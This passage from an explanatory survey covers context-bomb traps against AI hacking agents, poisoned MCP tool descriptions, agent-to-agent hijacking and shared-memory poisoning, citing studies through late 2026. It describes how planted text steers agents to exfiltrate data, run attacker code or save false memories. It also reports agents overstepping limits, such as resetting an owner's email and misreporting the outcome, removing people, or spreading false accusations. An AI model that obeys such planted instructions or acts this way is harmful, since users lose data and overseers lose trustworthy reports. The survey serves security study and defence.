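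The strongest attackers' success rates fell the most. Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of clean runs and in none of the runs with the bomb. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* adds that Gemini's rate of full takeover fell from 60% to zero. Kimi was the least affected and still completed an attack path in 22% of runs, down from 80%. The defence may still fail sometimes, because each model had only about 15 runs on average in each condition, and an attacker that really succeeds 18% of the time would fail 15 times in a row about once in 20 tries. As with Mantis, Tracebit didn't compare the bomb with a plain decoy. But a plain decoy doesn't halt a model, so it is unlikely to explain most of a fall this large.

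A context bomb could also stop the defender's own agents. Tracebit responds that a company can choose text that affects only models it doesn't use, and that an agent doing ordinary work usually reads only the secret it needs, whereas an intruder reads them all. The second argument works for an agent that fixes a broken service, but it is much weaker for one that searches for exposed passwords or investigates a break-in, which may have to read everything an intruder would. A company with agents like that needs to keep them away from the decoys or choose text that doesn't affect their models.

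### Models without guardrails

Schneier (2026) objected in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that context bombs work only on agents with guardrails, and he expected more attackers to run models without them. Tracebit had not tested such models in July, but in September it tested Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download, and an "abliterated" version of it, whose weights had been edited to make refusals less likely.

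Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reports that the original texts failed on both versions. This supports Schneier, though not quite for the reason he gave. The unmodified Qwen carried on even though it still had its trained refusals. Tracebit had designed the bombs to set off the checks that a provider runs around a model, and someone who downloads a model can run it without those checks. An attacker may therefore escape a context bomb by hosting the model, without editing it.

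Tracebit then wrote a new text that used prompt injection to tell the agent to halt, and it stopped both versions in initial tests. This meets the objection, but the defence now depends on the model obeying instructions it finds in its data, whereas the first bombs depended on the model or provider refusing forbidden subjects. *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train models, and build the software around them, to resist such instructions. This resistance may develop more slowly in the modified models that criminals prefer, but that is a guess.

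Removing a model's guardrails may also make it a less effective attacker. Across 82 runs in the simulated AWS account, the abliterated model gained administrator access 2.3% of the time and the original 20.5%, consistent with 1 of 43 runs and 8 of 39. The abliterated model also took more than twice as long to reach its first critical action. Tracebit warns that the setups differed in other ways, so the editing may not be the cause.

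### Attackers who expect a trap

A reader of Schneier's blog predicted that context bombs would be short-lived, because attackers would notice the halted runs, check their logs and add filters. Pasquini and colleagues had already conceded that an attacker who knows Mantis's decoys can tell the agent to avoid them or remove the planted phrases from what it reads. Tracebit published its texts so that other defenders could use them, but this also makes them easier for attackers to filter.

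If prompt injection is never fully fixed, as David C suspects, attackers can't fully protect their agents either. But they can block a known injection text without a complete fix. As Pasquini and colleagues hoped, the lasting effect may be that attackers have to put a human back in the loop and so lose much of the speed and low cost of automation.

Attackers can also look for decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) tests an attacking agent that knows the signs of common honeypots. *Say Shibboleth* reports that the agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included these signs, and in 19% when it didn't. Anyone can study an open-source honeypot in advance, so a decoy built for one company would probably be harder to spot.

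Spotting decoys is useful only if the agent then makes good decisions. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, treat this as a problem of spending a limited budget, in which the agent must decide whether to continue with a suspicious machine or skip it. Their policy helped agents compromise machines in a mixed group of real systems and honeypots. A simple version of the choice shows what is at stake. Let $q$ be the agent's estimate of the chance that a machine is a honeypot, $p$ its chance of breaking in if the machine is real, $V$ the value of doing so and $c$ the cost of trying. The attempt is worthwhile if

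$$(1-q)\,p\,V > c.$$

Defenders usually try to make $q$ too low for the decoys. Making $q$ too high for the real machines can be just as useful, because the agent then leaves those machines alone.

In October, Tracebit tested a fake security report that listed real, vulnerable resources and labelled them as decoys. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* found that with the report alone, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in fewer of their runs than without it. Some agents believed the warnings and stopped early, leaving the real targets untouched. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, however, reached objectives sooner with the report. This is probably because the report names real weaknesses, so it gives an agent that doesn't believe the labels a list of targets.

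### Tests on late-2026 models

The July results are already out of date because models improved quickly at hacking during 2026. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't test traps of this kind. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the original context bombs might have done little to a model without them. A setup error also gave the models extra starting access.

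Tracebit's October study tested nine traps against seven models, separately and together, with a limit of two hours per run. By then Tracebit was using "context bomb" for any trap that targets an agent's reasoning, including encrypted files that take effort to crack and a password-recovery service full of delays. The baseline this time contained ordinary decoys, so the comparison shows what the new traps added. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the best results were a 91% cut in attack success and a 23-fold rise in the cost of a successful attack. With all nine traps in place, GPT-6 Astra ran for nearly nine times as long and completed fewer than half as many objectives, though it still completed some.

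In November Tracebit repeated the exercise with AntiFox, a modified copy of ARTEX. Without any decoys or traps, the agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* gives these results with all nine traps:

| Model | Runs that reached an objective | Median time until the agent touched a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 of 10 | 1 min 31 s |
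| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 10 | 12 min 36 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 5 of 9 | 2 min 43 s |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 3 min 54 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 of 10 | 4 min 6 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 of 10 | 1 min 46 s |

The total, 11 of 59, is far too low to be due to chance, and it is the best available evidence that traps still work on recent models. GPT-6 Astra got past the same number of traps in October, so its zero here can't be attributed to the model alone. The software around the model had changed, which may matter as much as the model. GLM-5.3 reached an objective in more than half of its runs, so traps alone are not enough to protect a system.

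Tracebit also built the test environment and scored the results. It runs each technique ten times per model with a matching control. But it acknowledges that while it was developing the environment, some agents recognised the fake AWS, found footholds that earlier agents had left, or completed attacks that the scoring code missed. An agent that suspects a test may behave differently from one attacking a real company, and no published trial has yet shown how these traps perform against real intruders.

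The alerts may prove more dependable than the traps. Agents touched a decoy in all 59 runs, usually within five minutes. Google's incident responders have seen an attacker using ARTEX go from a first compromised account to deep access in as little as 15 minutes, so an alert that early still leaves some time to act. The traps can give defenders more time. When GLM-5.3 did reach an objective, it typically took 48 minutes. Tracebit quotes similar advice from OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference, which was to use honey-tokens and deception because an agent that can't tell which credentials are safe to use has to slow down.

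## Poisoned tools and messages in connected agent systems, 2025 to 2026

Agents doing ordinary work have to read what servers send back, just as intruding agents do. Two recent standards have greatly increased how much of this content comes from strangers. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other.

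### Where the standards assume trust

Before MCP, connecting an agent to a tool usually meant writing code for that pair, so $n$ agents and $m$ tools could need up to $n \times m$ connectors. Under a common standard, each agent and each tool needs only one, so ten agents and 50 tools need 60 connectors instead of up to 500. The standard also means that an agent can load a tool written by someone its developer has never heard of.

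A program that offers tools over MCP is called a server. When an agent connects, the server sends it a list of tools with a description of each. To use a tool, the model fills in its parameters, such as a file name or web address, and the server runs the tool and returns the output.

In A2A, each agent publishes an "agent card", a short file listing what the agent can do and how to reach it. A second agent reads the card, sends a task and gets back a result. The two agents may belong to different companies. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources predicts in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that such contact will increase as companies' customers and suppliers deploy their own agents, including some that the companies don't know about.

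At each step the receiver has to take something on trust:

| What arrives | Who wrote it | What the receiver tends to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Whoever runs the server | It concerns only that tool and has not changed |
| Tool parameters | The agent's model, drawing on everything in its context | The user wanted this request |
| Tool output | The tool, or the author of a page or file it fetched | It is information and not an instruction |
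| Agent card | The other agent's owner | The agent is what the card claims |
| Another agent's reply | A model whose context the receiver cannot see | The other agent checked what it read |

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, identifies two of these assumptions as the basis of MCP. The agent's software trusts the server to limit each tool to its proper effects, and the server trusts that parameters come from an authorised agent that has vetted them. Mohiuddin notes that both assumptions often fail. The model writes the parameters, so anyone who can plant text in its context can influence them.

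The draft also states that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements. This seems to conflict with MCP's authentication rules, which govern how a server establishes who is calling. In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) traces the history of these rules through the official change logs and warns that older servers may not meet the current ones.

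Stricter authentication blocks unauthorized agents but does little about planted text. If a planted instruction leads a properly authenticated agent to request a file, the request arrives with valid credentials, so authentication won't stop it. Kale (2026), who builds agent systems on MCP, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the large revision of July 2026 moved security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems at each end. If he is right, two companies that follow the standard may have very different protection.

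A2A initially had a similar gap. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) reports that it had encrypted channels and standardised discovery, but no special safeguards for payment credentials or identity documents beyond expiring access tokens. An agent with overly broad permissions could therefore pass such data to another agent without breaking the protocol's rules.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

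SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration in which the security company Invariant Labs used a tool's description to make an agent act against its user. The user connected the agent to a legitimate WhatsApp server, then added a second server that offered a "random fact of the day". The second server's tool description was harmless at first, but the server later replaced it with one containing instructions for using the WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to a phone number the attacker controlled.

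The attack needed no flaw in the WhatsApp server, which sent a message as requested. The attacker had no access to the WhatsApp account and relied on the agent's access instead.

The user's approval didn't stop the attack because the user had approved the fact tool before its description changed. The attack also worked without the agent calling that tool, since the description was already in its context. The harmful request went to WhatsApp, which the user had already approved and wanted the agent to use, and the message looked ordinary.

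SmarterArticles goes a little too far in concluding that the demonstration made approval prompts irrelevant. A prompt that displayed the full message and the recipient's number before every send would have given an alert user a chance to stop the message. But someone who approves dozens of requests a day will probably stop reading them, and most of the value of an agent comes from not having to check each step. A more reliable defense would be for the software to store the description the user approved and ask again if it changes. This would have caught the fact tool, but not a tool whose description was poisoned from the start.

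Invariant's demonstration showed that the attack was possible, and *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark built from 45 real MCP servers, measured how often such attacks succeed. It tested agents running on 20 models by giving them poisoned tool descriptions. The most susceptible model, OpenAI's o1-mini, did what the attacker wanted in 72.8% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. A low refusal rate doesn't imply an equally high success rate, because an agent can also fail to carry out an attack through incompetence. The models tested are well behind those of late 2026.

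Attackers now use indirect injection more widely, through tool descriptions and other routes. SmarterArticles reports that the security company Check Point detected roughly five times as many cases in May 2026 as in March, approaching 1% of the prompts it observed. Some of that rise could reflect better detection.

### When one agent refuses and another obeys

A poisoned tool reaches an agent directly, but in a multi-agent system an agent can also receive the attacker's request from another agent that has read a malicious page or file. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov studied this in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) and called it hijacking because the attacker takes over the flow of work between agents.

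Researchers tested teams of AI agents built with open-source frameworks, including Microsoft's AutoGen and CrewAI. With GPT-4o as the model, malicious web content got the teams to run the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. For some combinations of model and orchestrator, the rate was 100%. These rates apply once a team has opened the malicious content, so they don't measure how often a team would encounter it in normal work.

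The attacks succeeded even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in July 2025 with working demonstrations, adds that they succeeded even when an agent explicitly recognised the text as unsafe.

The simplest of those demonstrations, built with Google's Agent Development Kit, has an orchestrator, a web agent that reads pages, and a code agent that runs code. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the orchestrator gives the job to the web agent. Text planted on the page causes the web agent to hand a task to the code agent, which runs the attacker's program.

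The code agent never sees the page. It receives a request to run code from the web agent, which normally sends it such requests. The web agent has no tool for running code, but it can run code through the code agent, which accepts its requests without checking where they came from. Trail of Bits describes the agents as confused deputies that launder malicious data for each other.

It is tempting to think that a team should be safer than one agent because an attack has to get past several models. Suppose that three agents must all be fooled and each detects the attack with probability $r$. If their chances are independent, the attack gets through with probability

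$$(1-r)^3,$$

which is 12.5% for $r = 0.5$. But independence is unrealistic if only the first agent sees the page. The other two see a routine request, so they detect almost nothing, and the attack gets through about $1-r$ of the time, or 50%. If the first agent passes the text on even after it recognises the danger, its detection is worthless too, and nearly every attack succeeds.

Trail of Bits argues that adding agents typically multiplies uncertainty instead of making a system more robust. This is right when each agent in a chain relies on the previous agent's report. The argument is less convincing when a second agent reads the original page and can veto the request, although the same text may well fool both agents if they run on the same model.

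Lee and Tiwari's earlier self-copying prompts also spread through teams of agents, but each agent had to reproduce the prompt accurately. In a hijacking, the web agent only has to pass work to the agent with the right tools, as agents in a team normally do.

#### Tools, loops and misplaced checks

In another Trail of Bits demonstration, the web agent has a tool whose name suggests that it makes search results safe, and the agent uses it automatically. When the tool encounters certain content, it inserts malicious text into the agent's response, and the hijack then proceeds as before. The agent can judge the tool only by its name and description, which the tool's author wrote.

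Loops between agents make an attack harder to trace. In one demonstration, the code agent can create web pages and the web agent can read them. Code from the first page creates a second page, the web agent reads it, and the team ends up with a standing instruction in memory to run any code it finds later. Someone investigating the final page might find nothing wrong with it, because the standing instruction arrived earlier.

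Trail of Bits also tried a defence in which a second model checks everything the web agent receives from the web. The attack still succeeded because the malicious text arrived with the user's request, which the designer had assumed was safe. Trail of Bits therefore recommends putting checks in the ordinary software that passes work between agents, since a misled agent can also give false assurances about its own security. It advises developers to ask first whether they need several agents.

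The post also claims more broadly that more capable models show higher attack rates. That fits the early research on spreading prompts, but demonstrations from July 2025 don't show whether it still holds for the models of late 2026.

### Six agents with email, chat and a command line

The hijacking experiments used teams designed to do one job. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a much messier situation. In February 2026, the researchers ran six agents in a live laboratory environment and invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks using them and trying to break them.

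The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects a model to messaging channels, files and tools. Each had its own virtual machine, stored memory, an email account and access to Discord, a group chat service. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the open model Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

OpenClaw's developers advise against sharing an agent among several people, and especially against letting untrusted people reach it through channels such as Discord. Shapira and colleagues did both in their setup. They also gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and let them edit their own operating instructions. The results therefore show what can go wrong in a loosely protected system, not how OpenClaw performs when people follow the advice. Many people ignore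 such advice, so the setup is still realistic.

Some failures involved a single agent. Ash agreed to keep a secret for a researcher who was not its owner and had no authority over it. When she asked it to delete the email containing the secret, it had no tool for doing so and proposed resetting the whole account. After she approved this twice, Ash disabled its own email client. It reported success, but the reset had harmed its owner without reliably removing the secret.

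Other failures spread between agents. One researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and keep a link to it. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added harmful instructions presented as rules for special holidays. The agent tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the server. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked, so the researcher's instructions could reach an agent the researcher had not approached.

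A different researcher posed as an agent's owner and got the agent to spread a false accusation about a person, including to other agents. In a third case, a researcher asked two agents to relay each other's messages, and they kept doing so for days. The relaying itself wasted resources, so the attack didn't depend on any false or hidden text.

Agents also used the same channels to warn each other. Doug noticed that a researcher was making similar suspicious requests to both it and Mira. It warned Mira, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy for such requests. Nobody had told them to do this. They also shared skills, such as when Doug helped Mira learn to download research papers.

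Two agents, Doug and Mira, together rejected a message from someone who claimed to be their owner and to have lost control of his Discord account. They were right to reject it, but their check was flawed because they confirmed the owner's identity through the same Discord account that the sender said was compromised. Their agreement then made the conclusion look better supported than it was. If the account had been stolen, the same reasoning would have led both agents to trust the thief.

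The study cannot show that Claude agents tend to warn each other while Kimi agents tend to pass on attacks, because the two groups also had different owners and met different people. Shapira and colleagues set out to find vulnerabilities, for which one clear case is enough, rather than estimate how common they are. People also started most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, but these agents rarely used this feature. Agents that acted more independently could spread both attacks and warnings much faster.

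### The October 2026 disclosure

In October 2026 Mohiuddin, whose draft describes MCP's trust assumptions, announced that five organisations had fixed the same kind of flaw in their MCP servers after he reported it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, names them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

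The disclosure reports a specific flaw, which the organisations confirmed or fixed, and makes a wider argument about agents that trust each other by default. The evidence for the flaw is much stronger than the evidence for the argument.

The flaw is server-side request forgery. An MCP server accepts an address from an agent and contacts it without checking where it leads. Anyone who can influence the agent can then make the server contact internal systems that outsiders can't reach. This design relies on the agent, or its user, having a good reason to supply the address.

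Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), published on 31 July, is the primary record for the most serious of the five. It credits Mohiuddin and confirms that a malicious prompt could trigger the flaw, which affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. The software cleaned up its input but then followed redirects to other addresses without checking them. Google rated the severity at 8.0 out of 10. NIST, the US standards agency, lists this score in *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) but gives no assessment of its own. The official record included no known exploitation when Google published it.

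Google's fix restricts which network addresses the server may contact. Most of the public information about the other cases comes from Mohiuddin, who wrote that JPMorgan's disclosure team confirmed a medium-severity finding and deployed a fix, and that Weaviate limited the relevant settings to Google's own addresses. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, one that checked each address against an approved list and one that fetched from any address. The approved list shows that the developers had thought about the danger, so this looks more like an oversight than a decision to trust agents.

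Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that this "stopped being a guess" with the five reports. The reports partly support him, but web developers were making this mistake long before MCP existed, and five positive findings don't show how many servers he examined without finding it. With MCP, a model chooses the address, often after reading text from strangers, which makes the old flaw easier to reach.

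#### Trust that passes from agent to agent

Mohiuddin uses the term "protocol pivoting" for what happens after the first agent falls for planted text. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, describes three scenarios. An attacker may enter through MCP and gain power through A2A, impersonate an agent over A2A to reach tools on MCP, or plant text in one protocol that affects what an agent does in the other. The preprint argues that the designers of each protocol assumed theirs would operate alone.

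In an example from Mohiuddin's draft, an agent reads a planted instruction and uses an MCP tool on an internal service. It then delegates a task to a second agent, which inherits the trust that others place in the first. The second agent negotiates with an outside company under the first agent's identity. The company sees a request from a customer it knows and cannot tell that the request began with a planted instruction.

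This extends the laundering that Triedman and colleagues demonstrated inside one team to several systems and owners. Their results make the cross-protocol chain plausible, but the draft presents it as an area for further analysis, and Mohiuddin had tested his scanning tool only on servers built to contain the flaws. Antipov (2026) is more dramatic in the headline of *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, which announces that agents have learned to infect each other with commands. The disclosure documents no such infection in a working system.

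The vendors' replies concern only which addresses a server may contact, so they don't resolve the problem. Google's fix would stop a hijacked agent from using the Toolbox to reach a forbidden internal system, but not from asking a second agent with legitimate access to act on its behalf. Mohiuddin also told Stanciuc's readers that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still had open findings in October.

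Antipov advises treating messages from other agents as untrusted input and requiring separate authorisation for sensitive actions. Signing the messages would let a receiver confirm which agent sent a request, but in Mohiuddin's example the sender is genuine.

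## Poisoned memory that several agents share, 2025 to 2026

Agents that share a memory can mislead each other without exchanging messages. A false entry that one agent saves can affect another weeks later, when nobody remembers where it came from.

### How agents remember

An agent starts each session without the previous session's context, so its software keeps a long-term store of information that may be useful later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways agents write to such a store. An agent may follow an instruction in its context to save something. It may have standing instructions to save whatever seems useful. The software may condense a long session into a summary once the context fills up, and some agents turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. In all but the first case the model decides what to keep, so a claim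 from a stranger's web page can enter memory without anyone asking the agent to save it.

To find entries again, many stores use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For a request with vector $\mathbf{q}$ and an entry with vector $\mathbf{m}$, the software calculates

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{m}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{m}\|}$$

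and adds the few entries with the highest scores to the context. The score measures relevance and not truth, so a false note about older phones can score as well as a true one.

A poisoned entry does harm only if an agent stores it, retrieves it and acts on it. Suppose agents retrieve a stored entry in 30% of their tasks and act on it in 20% of those. The entry then affects 6% of all tasks. If a single agent does 20 tasks, that is about one task, but if 50 agents share the store and do 20 tasks each, it is about 60.

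*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) distinguishes a malicious agent that writes falsehoods to shared memory from an honest agent that reads something malicious and saves it there. The honest agent is harder to guard against because it is authorized to write to that memory.

### Attackers who can edit the store

The early attacks assumed a powerful attacker. The attack in *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) requires an attacker who can add entries to the memory store and a user request that contains a particular phrase. The phrase makes the agent retrieve the planted entries, which are examples of harmful actions for it to copy.

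The test covered agents for driving, answering questions and managing hospital records. The attacker planted 20 of the 23,000 entries in the driving agent's memory store. On average across the agents, planted entries filled the search results 81.2% of the time, and the attack had its intended effect, such as a collision, 62.6% of the time. The abstract's figure of over 80% fits the first number better than the second. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by an average of 0.74%.

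The attack still worked between 47% and 62% of the time against two simple defences, filtering out odd-looking requests and rephrasing them. The main results for these defences cover only attack success, not how the filters affected ordinary users.

### Attackers who can only talk to the agent

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user account on an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker has no direct access to the memory store and no control over other users' requests.

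In one version, the attacker asks about a patient and gets the agent to reason that this patient's data is now stored in someone else's record. The agent saves its reasoning as an example of how to handle such requests. When another user asks about the same patient, the agent retrieves the example and looks up the wrong person.

The tests covered agents for hospital records, shopping and exam questions, all using GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Across these agents, 98.2% of attempts produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later requests went wrong. The share of later requests that went wrong ranged from 57% on one hospital dataset to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o. On three of the four datasets, the agents handled unrelated requests almost as well as before, but the exam agent's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

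The hospital agent started with only four genuine records, which made the attack easier. As the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one hospital dataset fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% on the other hospital dataset and in shopping.

Giving each user a separate memory would block this attack, but would also remove the shared experience that makes a common memory useful. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but that is much harder than typing a question, so separation would still help a lot.

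They also asked GPT-4o to flag any risky request. On one hospital dataset, it flagged 123 of 135 malicious requests but also 34 of 50 ordinary ones, enough false alarms to make the agent nearly unusable. On the other, it flagged 121 of 135 malicious requests and 3 of 50 ordinary ones. On shopping requests, it raised no false alarms but missed most attacks.

### Attackers who never contact the agent

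By 2026, researchers were testing attacks in which the attacker could only place text in something the agent would read. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 tests on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. The poison entered memory in 34% of tests on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Once in memory, it affected a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

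The agents used the same model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more freely and loads its saved memory at the start of every session, which helps it remember but also makes it easier to poison. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model triggers a search.

Dash and colleagues also tried four filters built to catch prompt injection:

| Filter | Caught, with an explicit instruction or similar signal | Caught, without one | False alarms on harmless text |
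|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |

PromptArmor is clearly the best of these, but it still missed more than half of the attacks that merely stated something false. Like the false project note, these attacks contain no instructions for a filter to detect. After PromptArmor was adapted to memory attacks, its overall detection rate fell from 68% to 62%.

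#### Emails and calendar invites

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, July 2026) studied office assistants that read email and calendar invites. In its example, an attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address and later sends mail meant for the colleague to the attacker.

The tests covered 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four models, each time starting from memories of a simulated working week. The assistants stored the poison about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. ExpeL was the least vulnerable design, probably because it treats memories as past examples rather than facts. Its resistance did not extend to a standard prompt injection, which it obeyed 92% of the time, while most of the other designs almost never did.

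Their defence, AM-Sentry, uses a language model to score each candidate memory before the assistant saves it, based partly on how trustworthy the source is. A second check screens memories when the assistant retrieves them. With the strictest scoring and the second check, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with the three stronger models and 20% with Llama 3.1 8B.

The defence made the memory only slightly less useful. For one memory design, A-Mem, recall scores mostly fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Torres and colleagues wrote that test themselves, and a real office may depend more on news from outsiders, such as a client's new address, which the strict scoring marks as suspect. The attackers also didn't know about the defence.

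#### Following one poisoned result

*MemPoison* (2026) objects that earlier attacks fail against memory systems that store selectively. That is too strong, judging by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, who added poison to a single tool result and followed it through later tasks in five memory systems. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Luna, before the attackers had tuned their text:

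| Memory system | Poison stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |

Mem0 extracts short facts and discards the rest, which stopped some of the poison but far from all of it. Graphiti stored nearly all of the poison but retrieved it much less often. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had kept the poison word for word, but its search returned only short facts that left the poison out.

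When attackers tuned their text to each memory system, they affected between 9% and 46% of later tasks. Agents that acted on the poisoned text also saved new records of what they had done, which spread the poison within memory, so deleting the original entry would not have removed all of it. In A-MEM, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved the tuned poison retrieved at least one of these new records.

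A long history of harmless conversation made the poison much less effective. With about 48 earlier sessions in memory and tasks from several kinds of work, even tuned poison affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in Letta. In 45% of runs, Memora still went wrong at least once. A low rate per task is therefore much less reassuring when many agents share the store.

### Memories that choose tools

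A poisoned memory can also change how an agent does a job. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (March 2026) gave agents a safe and a risky version of each tool. The attacker used ordinary interaction to get the agent to save a preference for the risky version.

The agents used GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 36 tools from each of two popular collections, LangChain and LlamaIndex. In later sessions they chose the risky tool in 97% to 100% of tests. A similar attack got them to carry out steps in an unsafe order, such as making a transfer before the audit, in 53% to 69% of tests. Agents with clean or harmless memories did neither.

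These rates are high partly because the agents' instructions told them to put stored preferences ahead of default guidelines. But removing that instruction lowered success only to 94% for GPT and Claude and left Gemini at 100%. Adding 100 harmless records also made little difference. The planted preference probably concerned exactly the tool the task called for, so it ranked well above the harmless records in the search.

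Summarising conversations before saving them cut the share of attacks that entered memory to between 61% and 64%, but every attack that got through still worked.

Xu and colleagues then put developers' rules and users' preferences in separate stores and told the agent that the rules take priority. This cut the attack's success rate on LangChain to 8% for GPT and 3% for Claude, but only to 64% for Gemini. On LlamaIndex, the rates were 6% for GPT, 58% for Claude and 100% for Gemini. Separate stores without the priority instruction usually helped very little. The main comparison doesn't measure how often the defence made agents ignore harmless preferences, which is the obvious way it could annoy users.

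### One false policy, three agents

*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests a memory store that several agents actually share. One agent looks up a company's policies, a second summarises what they require and a third writes a report for executives. All three search the same store, and the software saves their output back to it after each session.

The attacker uploads one document through the normal route. It reads like internal policy and leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules keep out of such reports. It contains no override command or other obvious sign of an attack, and the agents also have 90 genuine documents to draw on.

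The researchers tested 70 such documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. Of these, 65 got past two specialist filters and made the main model, gpt-oss-20b, break the rules more often. These 65 raised the share of outputs that broke the rules by an average of 69 percentage points with that model and by 51 to 64 points with four others. AprielGuard, a filter whose training covered memory poisoning, flagged nothing in 508 checks.

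Ahad and colleagues ran 14 of the strongest planted documents on four models for up to 20 sessions and tracked the share of outputs that still followed the real rules. By session 5 this share had fallen to 19.3% of its level in the first poisoned session, and it was the same at session 20. If a third of outputs followed the rules at first, only about 6% would have done so by session 5. Without the planted document, the share rose slightly. Saving reports back to the store may have added to the damage, because later agents could find earlier violations there and treat them as normal.

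The extent of the violations is less clear. A text search found the forbidden field in 19.5% of outputs, while a judge model found it in 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues attribute the gap to the many reports that include the identifier without using its exact name. That is plausible, but it makes any estimate of the harm depend heavily on how much one trusts the judge model.

#### Why investigators may blame the model

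Suppose a company finds customer numbers in a report to its board. No filter flagged a problem, so the company suspects the model and retrains it. But the false policy is still in the memory store, so the next report has the same fault.

Ahad and colleagues argue that this mistake is unavoidable for anyone who examines only the model's behaviour, because a badly behaved model with clean memory could do anything that a sound model does with poisoned memory. They tested three automated methods for tracing failures on 64 cases in which the planted document was to blame. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The paper's headline result, that every failure was attributed to the model, applies only to the first method.

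A human investigator would probably do better. In 59 of the 65 effective cases, the main model's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. Anyone who read that reasoning and checked who had issued the policy would have had a strong lead. The argument is much more convincing for a company that keeps only the finished reports. The cycle of repeated retraining is also hypothetical and did not happen to any company in the study.

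#### The three defences

The first defence finds the planted document after the harm has occurred. It removes entries one at a time, starting with those that agents retrieve most, and reruns the system until the violations stop. It identified the document in 21 of 24 usable cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. It doesn't block any documents, but it takes computing time, up to 276 runs with 91 entries and three runs per test. In the three cases it missed, the main model kept producing patient identifiers after the document was removed, because it picked them up from clinical text that had built up in memory.

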